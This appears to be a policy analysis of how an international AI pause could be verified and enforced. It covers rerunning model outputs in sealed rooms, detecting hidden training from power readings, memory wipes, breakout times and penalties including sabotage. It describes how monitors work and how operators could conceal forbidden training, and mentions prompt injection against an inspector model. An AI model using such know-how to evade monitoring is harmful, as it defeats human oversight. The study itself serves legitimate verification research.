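Suppose a developer promises to serve only a model that has passed agreed tests. At the time of the tests, the developer gives the verifier a hash of the model's weights. Later the verifier challenges an answer that the model gave to a customer. The operator loads the weights into the sealed room, where the clusters check that the hash of these weights matches that of the tested model. The clusters then run the model on the customer's prompt and check whether it produces the recorded answer.

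Even an honest operator might fail a simple version of this test, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order depending, for example, on how many requests they are handling together. Occasionally the difference changes a word in the output, and then every word after it may change too.

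In Cankaya's solution, the operator records what affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work is spread across chips, the software and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model serves customers. The verifier can then use these records to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of about four billion weights, but the software is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

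Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has also published software that makes a frontier model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If that holds up in practice, a Chinese developer has already solved part of the problem for its own purposes.

A looser test, called DiFR, accepts differences small enough to come from rounding. It is quicker than an exact rerun and can detect some changes to a model, such as storing its weights less precisely. But it leaves the operator some freedom to hide data, which an exact rerun would take away.

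A successful match shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer was permitted. To check that, Cankaya suggests that an AI model inside the sealed room read the sampled material and report only a short verdict. The inspecting model would have to resist prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads so that the model follows them. It would also have to make judgements less clear-cut than arithmetic. For example, an American and a Chinese inspector model could reasonably reach different verdicts on whether an explanation of a virus counts as forbidden help.

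Verifiers could rerun a sample of training steps in a similar way, starting from one saved version of the weights and checking that the declared data produces the next one. Capturing the evidence is harder than for inference, where a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained group with one monitored connection to everything else. A training run may join tens of thousands of chips, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one group, which reveals less about what happens inside, or tap internal cables that carry far more data. Amodo is still testing whether simple glass splitters work at those data rates.

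### How many records to rerun

The verifier can rerun a sample of the work, just as inspectors can check a sample of the chips. Suppose a fraction f of an operator's records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record, so the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

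If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. Cankaya's draft gives results for other cases.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

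Three thousand checks are as effective at a site that answers ten billion requests as at one that answers ten million. The verifier can also spread them out, since checking 300 records a day for ten days gives the same 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, though detection may take longer.

The number of checks needed depends on how small a misuse the rule requires the verifier to detect. If each record represents an equal amount of computing, 0.1% of the work at a 200,000-chip site equals the output of 200 chips. But MIRI's draft treaty regulates clusters even slightly larger than 16 H100s. To have a 95% chance of detecting a misuse that small at a 200,000-chip site, the verifier would need about 37,000 checks.

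Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If one answer in a million gives forbidden help with a weapon, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. Random reruns are much better for enforcing a ban on large training projects than a ban on individual dangerous answers.

The formula assumes that a check on a false record always catches it. If a check catches a false record only half the time, and 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, rather than 95%. Honest sites can also fail checks. If one rerun in a thousand fails for technical reasons, 3,000 checks will produce about three failures. Cankaya says the two sides would have to run tests to learn how often honest systems fail, and agree in advance how to tell an error from cheating.

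Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced a given answer. Researchers have generated such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers were false. Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computing. But existing proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

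### What a power meter can detect

A verifier learns much less from a power meter than from a rerun, but doesn't need to see any of the operator's data. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use is usually less regular when the chips are serving customers.

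In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and tested it on simulated power readings. When the operator was not trying to hide the training, the detector recognised at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required at least two readings per second. With one per second, detection fell to 33%.

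A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over time and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for a whole run. They tried eight methods of concealment, most of which hid little. The table shows how many runs the detector caught with each of the two versions of the most effective method.

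| Concealment | Caught within an hour | Within six hours | After a day | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive version | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Less expensive version | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The version that needs less extra compute thus escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day. Watching for longer would not help much, because in nearly all the runs that escaped, the evidence was not building up. The extra compute is itself a deterrent, since an operator that needs 93% more would take almost six months to finish a three-month run on the same chips. The operator could reduce the extra compute to about 81% by adjusting its training settings. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra compute on a language model with just 30 million weights, and it could be different for a frontier model.

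The simulation is another reason for caution, because the researchers devised its model of inference themselves and had not compared it with real power readings. Its model of training draws on published measurements. The detector also responds to any work with a rhythm similar to training, which could include large batches of legitimate inference. At a site where some training is allowed, it could not easily tell a permitted run from a forbidden one.

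*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related idea on real hardware a month later. A sensor clamped to a power cable recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew over 23.4 hours while running a model with 168 million weights. The detector learned the declared work's current pattern and flagged everything else, rather than looking for training.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically after three seconds. Kimpson also reports that earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, reached 97% or 98% accuracy, but that one fell to 43% against a disguise it had not encountered before.

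The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It served a model for less than half an hour. It raised no false alarms in that period, but the true rate while serving a model could still be as high as six an hour. Even one every 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site. With a sensor on each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

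The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. An omission is easy to notice because the detector raises constant alarms, but if the recording contains forbidden work, the detector may later ignore such work without any sign of a problem. The verifier must therefore supervise the recording, repeat it on different days and test the detector with known examples of training. This would be manageable for a site that serves a few models, but much harder for a research laboratory that changes its software every day.

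A site's total energy use by itself puts only a loose limit on how much hidden work the site could do. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can also rerun the declared work and see how much power it should have used.

### The first pilots

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR reruns on a rack of H200s.

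In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the start-up Lucid describes a second pilot, its own, on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded on them. The pilot relies partly on security features inside the chips, which Cankaya's design avoids.

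The most valuable part of Lucid's project may be how it tests the equipment. The institute will try to defeat the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance, and they have agreed to publish the results whether or not the system withstands the tests. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. The project has 18 months to do this, and Lucid says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

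Lucid also summarises a progress report by Amodo, which found that the mathematical methods for rerunning AI work have advanced well, but most of the other work needed for a working system has not. Amodo rates four areas as not on track: the security of the rerun computers, the reporting of results, the installation of taps and the physical security of sites. Attempts to break a recomputation system have not started.

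### The trouble with wiping memory

A hidden model could sit in a data centre's memory between inspections. A verifier can rule this out by making the operator overwrite all of that memory. The verifier sends a short random seed, which the operator's machines use to generate enough data to fill their memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. That is too little time to generate the data again, so the machines can answer correctly only if they have stored it, which leaves no room for anything else.

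samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports Amodo's first tests of this method. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the software wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From tests on more powerful hardware, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Amodo had to correct its original figures because they left out part of a security requirement.

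Disks are much slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes because its write speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might help, but Amodo has not yet tested this.

All the connected machines also have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move a file from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has no method for wiping it yet. The wiping software also needs some memory of its own, which Amodo hopes to keep below one gigabyte. That is too small for a frontier model but large enough for other useful data.

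### The cost to normal work

Wiping would interrupt normal work more than any other part of the system. A daily 43-minute wipe or a monthly 24-hour wipe would take up 3% of a machine's time. Wiping only the working memory once a week would take up less than half a percent.

The other checks can run while the site serves customers. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, the gateway holds traffic for about a hundredth of a second, which few users would notice. The operator would have to store its traffic and keep detailed records of its software, but Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to cost a negligible amount compared with the data centre. Reruns need few chips because the verifier checks only a sample.

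Cankaya thinks states and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. These figures are targets. Plan A estimates a cost of 0.1–1%, but nobody has measured the actual cost because nobody has yet installed a complete system in a large data centre.

### What remains unbuilt

No public project has yet combined a full-speed gateway, a sealed room with computers from rival states, and a way to detect secret transmissions sent by radio or through power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block such transmissions completely and suggests keeping them below about a thousand bits per second at the monitored servers. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

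Scale is the next problem. Lucid's pilot has 16 chips, while a frontier data centre may have more than 100,000. Lucid says nobody has solved how to scale up from one to the other, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices on the cables and proving that workers have installed each device correctly.

An agreement that took effect soon would therefore have to start with simpler rules. States could combine inspections, whistleblowers and power meters to enforce a ban on large training runs at declared sites, although the meters would first need testing at a real data centre. They could not yet let a rival train freely if it followed agreed code, or serve any model that had passed agreed tests. Those rules would restrict ordinary business much less, but the equipment to verify them is still being designed and piloted.

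## Breakout time and the response to cheating

Evidence of cheating is useful only if it comes early enough for the other side to act on it. An arrangement between rivals therefore has to pass a test:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the cheater has the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. Response time includes deciding as well as acting. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites an American assessment of the START treaty that separates collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters, and taking countermeasures in time. The judgment could take weeks if the evidence is an odd power reading that might have an innocent cause.

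### The one-year target in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce the uranium for one bomb, to be at least a year. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that the deal achieved this by capping Iran's stockpile and limiting it to 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment. If inspectors had noticed a violation after one month, governments would have had about 11 months to respond.

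The figure covered only enrichment at Iran's declared plants. US intelligence thought building the bomb itself would take about a year, although Iran could have done much of that work while it was still enriching. US intelligence also thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, a route known as "sneak-out".

In May 2025, US defence intelligence estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce the uranium for a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Even a return to the deal's limits would not have restored the one-year margin, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

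A state could cheat on an AI agreement in the same two ways. It could expel inspectors from its declared data centres and use the chips there, or use chips it had never declared. Better AI methods would also shorten breakout time, probably much faster than better centrifuges did.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

The time a state needs to train a model is roughly:

time = training compute / (chips × speed × utilisation)

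Suppose the forbidden model needs 10²⁷ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable figure for a new frontier model. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40% is a plausible utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the chip achieves in practice. Ten thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and need 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years, to train the model.

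The last column of the table shows what happens if better methods cut the compute needed to a ninth.

| H100-equivalents | What the number represents | Time for 10²⁷ operations | After a ninefold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find | 7.9 years | 10.6 months |
| 100,000 | Ten such sites working together | 9.5 months | 32 days |
| 660,000 | Middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 44 days | 5 days |
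| 1.12 million | Chips that Epoch AI attributed to China without naming all the owners | 26 days | 3 days |
| 1.5 million | The largest known data centre, in Memphis | 19 days | 2 days |

If a state hides its chips, the difficulty is detecting them. A state with 10,000 secret chips would need eight years to break out, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies many chances to expose it. A state with 660,000 would need six weeks if it could make them work together. For breakout to take at least a year, the hidden stock has to stay below about 79,000 H100-equivalents.

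A state that expels inspectors reveals its cheating on the first day, so other states have the whole breakout time to respond, but that time is very short. If the United States shut Chinese inspectors out of the Memphis site, China would have less than three weeks to respond. China could probably move almost as fast. If smuggled chips make up a third of its compute, as Epoch AI estimates, it has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, enough to finish the run in two weeks.

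These times could be too short, because the formula covers only one successful training run, not the experiments before it or the runs that fail. The formula also assumes that the chips work as a single cluster, which is hard to arrange if they are spread over dozens of secret sites. The times could also be too long, because a cheating state could continue training the best model it already had, which might need far fewer operations.

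### How quickly the thresholds go out of date

How soon a ninefold gain might arrive depends on how fast training efficiency grows, which means how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several measurements. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed in pre-training halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

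These figures mostly leave out improvements in post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include them and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Its headline figure of 60-fold depends on a subjective weighting of the levels, and the median is about sixteenfold.

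| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until a ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, pre-training only | 2.7× | 2.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 1.2–3.2 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× (2–50×) | 11 months (7 months to 3.2 years) |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 6 months |

The price of using a model falls faster than the lower of these estimates suggest, but it is a different measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, neither of which reduces the number of operations in a training run. Excluding these effects, the study estimates that efficiency grows about threefold a year.

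If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the largest hidden stock of chips that still leaves a year of breakout time would shrink from 79,000 H100-equivalents to 7,900 in 12 months, too few for satellites to find reliably. A fixed limit on training runs would weaken at the same rate. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. After three years of tenfold gains, a permitted run could match a model trained today with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. If efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, this would take seven years.

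An agreement might slow these gains, because many of them appear only at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers could no longer make their training runs larger, they would lose this source of progress. But better training data may explain even more of the recent gains, and a limit on compute would do less to stop improvements in data.

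A cheater may also lack the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A state whose developers needed ten times as much compute as the leader's would take ten times as long as the table shows, unless it stole the leader's methods.

### Automated research and stolen weights

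AI models that do AI research could shorten breakout time without a large training run, at least at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed number of chips. This work would be mostly inference and small experiments, so a ban on large training runs would miss much of it.

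Progress may be slower than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that automated researchers will still need compute to use new algorithms if those algorithms work best at large scale. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of virtual researchers may be hard to coordinate. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, but that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. A speed-up isn't certain, but a treaty's drafters would be unwise to set a limit that fails if one happens.

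Stolen weights are worse because the thief can skip training. In *The Closing Window*, a paper for MIRI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a handful to run. He concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and that it would be far easier to avoid training one. IFP thinks well-resourced states can already steal weights from American companies. If the stolen model could automate AI research, the thief could also use it to build its successor.

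### A long pause leaves less time to react

Suppose the leader and the laggard both stop improving their models but keep buying chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but each month the laggard could close it faster by cheating, because it has more compute. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, gives an example in which the laggard starts six months behind and compute doubles every six months.

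At the start of the pause, a cheating laggard would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. It would need more than six months because much of its progress normally comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating is therefore fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. If the laggard had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start.

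Gan also calculates that, with his chosen payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a laggard before it overtakes the leader is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start. But a laggard that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either party would agree to pay for in the example. Monitoring that deters a government that weighs the odds carefully may thus offer little protection against one that misjudges them or is desperate.

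Monitoring becomes more expensive as the time to react shrinks, and in Gan's main example cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If a government also needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan picked for illustration, but the direction of the result is more robust. A treaty needs either to limit chips or to detect cheating faster each year as they accumulate.

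### What each penalty can do, and how soon

The victim of cheating can resume racing, and in Stafford and Trager's game this threat sustains the deal. The victim needs nobody else's permission and can act within weeks if it has kept its researchers and chips ready. But the threat may not be credible if the victim paused because it thought a race might kill everyone. In Gan's main example, the threat is credible because restarting is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting only 0.6. When he assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the victim would rather wait, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible again after about six months.

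The leader can also stop sharing technology, and it can end hosted access in minutes. But a state that expects to have a better model within a month may not care. This penalty works best against slow, partial cheating by a state that still wants the next delivery.

Cutting off chip deliveries takes longer to have an effect. The cheater keeps the chips it already has, and most of the runs in the table above would finish before a missed delivery made any difference. Over several years a cut-off does much more harm, because the other side keeps adding newer chips. Rented computing power is different, because the owner can withdraw it at once. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that it reached through cloud services in Thailand. If such services were closed now, Washington would have less to threaten to withdraw later.

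Sanctions are slower still. UN sanctions on Iran returned more than six years after it began exceeding the limits of the 2015 deal, and long after its breakout time had fallen to about a week. Sanctions can punish a government for cheating or deter others from trying it, but they could hardly stop a training run that takes a month.

An attack can be fast enough, though it may not achieve much. Before the strikes of June 2025, US intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, puts the estimate since then at nine to twelve months. The strikes therefore added roughly half a year. They also left the world knowing much less about the programme, because the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The agency believes Iran still has about 441 kilograms of uranium compound enriched to up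 to 60%.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from bidding for AI dominance. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made such a bid, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres.

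The proposal is attractive because it needs little trust. No one has to sign a treaty or open a data centre to a rival. A cyberattack could also take effect within the few weeks available to respond to a breakout.

But an attacker can sabotage only the projects and chip stocks it can find, and without an agreement there are no inspectors to help it look. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to harden and hide their data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* mentions a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, which notes that technical advances can make deterrence temporary.

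It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A training run that will lead to dominance looks much like one that will lead to a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Barnett argues that there are no reliable signs before AI development passes a point of no return. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, but attacking on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons.

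Even a successful strike destroys only chips and buildings, not knowledge. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the victim could use other chips to resume training from the last copy. Cyberattacks that secretly corrupt a training run may do more lasting damage with less risk, but only until the victim discovers them.

Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers will also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible, and it partly answers the credibility problem Gan raises, since such leaders could sabotage a cheater instead of racing it. But a government that joined mainly to hold back its rival might prefer to race.

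Sabotage is most useful when a state expels inspectors from large, known sites, because its rival is alerted immediately and the sites can't be moved. Plan A proposes building each side's data centres where the other can destroy them without killing anyone, which would make the threat of sabotage easier to carry out. It also proposes chips that stop working without regular messages from the rival. These would be better still if they withstood tampering, because the rival could disable them by withholding the messages.

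### Which violations leave enough time

The table applies the test to the main kinds of cheating, using the training times above. The judgements in the last column assume that both states have chips and models roughly like today's.

| Violation | When the other side would find out | Breakout time | Could it respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training at a monitored site | Usually within a day, if power meters work as well as in simulations | Weeks or longer | Yes |
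| Expelling inspectors from the largest sites | At once | Two to four weeks | Only with chip locks, sabotage or a restart prepared in advance |
| Training on 10,000 hidden chips | Perhaps after years | About eight years, but under one after a ninefold gain | Probably, for now |
| Training on 100,000 hidden chips | Perhaps after months | 9.5 months | Doubtful |
| Training on 660,000 hidden chips | Perhaps after months | Six weeks, if the chips can work together | Probably not |
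| Secret research into better methods | Perhaps only when results appear | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Copying or stealing weights | Perhaps never | Minutes, plus the time to find chips | No |

Several of these answers depend on preparation. Governments that agreed in advance how to interpret a locked gate at a data centre and who may order each response could save days or weeks. Baker and colleagues list enforcement and ambiguous findings among the problems that remain even when the verification equipment works, but they think both may be manageable.

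No penalty can bring back stolen or copied weights, so states have to prepare by securing them and banning the creation of the most dangerous models.

### States that never join

A pact between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

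In a post about states that stay outside its proposed treaty, MIRI argues that a coalition could hold them back because coalition members would control the chips. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, or rent the coalition's computing power for forbidden work. Their existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world.

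States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, and poorer members would get help with the costs. A state that stayed out and moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat such states, but the precedents are mixed. North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions, and repeated sabotage delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Both countries, though, depended less on foreign suppliers for new centrifuges than most states do for AI chips.

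The formula supports MIRI's argument in the short run. A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 79 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. MIRI admits that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a compute-poor state many years. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the time needed would fall from 79 years to one after four years of progress. If it grew tenfold a year, the same fall would take just under two years.

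Those growth rates probably overstate what an isolated state could manage. In Gan's example, the laggard initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, and a halt would cut off most of that. But an isolated state would still have the open-weight models that anyone can download today, and it might start with more than 1,000 chips. Barnett warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. So the coalition would do better to form before those countries have large stocks of chips, and to bring in any that already do.

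A member that leaves is harder to restrain than a state that never joined. MIRI's draft treaty gives a departing state 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters. A state that left to race would have no reason to cooperate, and China or the United States could finish a frontier training run within the first month.

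## Whether the United States and China would accept such an arrangement

A government that intends to keep an agreement may still refuse to let inspectors in, because they will see more than what they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

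An arms race is expensive, so both sides should prefer an agreement that leaves them with the same relative power at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why they don't reach one, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by opening its territory to the other side. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

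An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal (the security requirement). In simplified notation, the transparency requirement is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλT − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret arms programme costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth T more to the cheating state than being punished. The left-hand side is the reward the cheating state puts at risk. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the monitoring state can offer for good behaviour. The cheating state loses this reward if the programme succeeds and becomes public, or if monitors detect it first, which they do with probability τ. A payoff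 one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 per period, or 20 in total when δ is 0.95. Without a deal they fight or race, which leaves 11 for the monitoring state and 5 for the monitored state, so S is 4. Secret arming costs 0.1, succeeds a fifth of the time and would raise the monitored state's payoff to 18, so T is 13. Monitoring then needs at least a 53% chance of detecting cheating in each period. If spies and satellites give only a 20% chance, the monitored state has to admit inspectors.

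The table applies both requirements to this example, on the assumption that each extra 10 percentage points of detection also raises the monitoring state's payoff from a conflict and lowers the other state's.

| Advantage from each extra 10 points | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most the monitored state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 58% | 95% | Yes |
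| 0.5 | 68% | 50% | No |

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gives away no advantage, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, even if a cheating state could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the rule that detection and response must together take less time than breakout. They reason that a state that detects cheating immediately is no worse off than if it had never made a deal. That might not be true of an AI pause, because a state that had stopped training models would start its response from further behind than if it had kept going.

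Iraq shows how the trade-off can ruin an agreement. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's fear that the United States, which was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow, would exploit what inspectors learned. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

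### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be most severe when a state keeps other secrets in the places inspectors visit, and when its government is generally secretive. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 technologies by whether an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology.

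| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". They expect AI to fall into it because inspectors could recognise a military AI system only by examining its inner workings.

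This is a strong argument against trying to verify a ban on military AI. It applies less to a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. But they would still be close to secrets, since a data centre that trains a frontier model may hold its weights, the developer's methods, customers' data and work for an intelligence agency. Details of its power supply and cooling would also help a saboteur.

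By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections should be less risky for the United States than for China, because private companies own most American data centres and a free press reports on them. China's government conceals more, so inspectors might discover more by accident. But American developers are ahead, so their training methods would be worth more to Chinese inspectors than Chinese methods would be to American ones.

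Checks that return only a verdict, such as reruns in a sealed room, could improve detection without revealing as much. In the example above, they would reduce the advantage that comes with each extra 10 points of detection. A state could also gather more information without the other's permission. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute. This might work for the largest sites, as it once did for battleships, but not for small hidden ones.

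Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't verify limits on a technology, they should agree on behaviour and watch for its effects. But a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Most of the understandings that the United States and China reached in 2026 are of this kind.

### Three summits in 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

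Presidents Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026.

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What remained undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start government talks | Which agencies would run them |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | A call for coordination on AI safety and, according to US officials, human involvement in major military actions | How this would work and who would check |

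The Beijing summit produced the first agreement on AI talks under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted. China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society found no matching American statement at the time. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does say that the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear arms control, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes its use here as a Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, including politics and trade.

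The September agreement was more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue. They held its first session during trade talks just before the summit and agreed to hold the next by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

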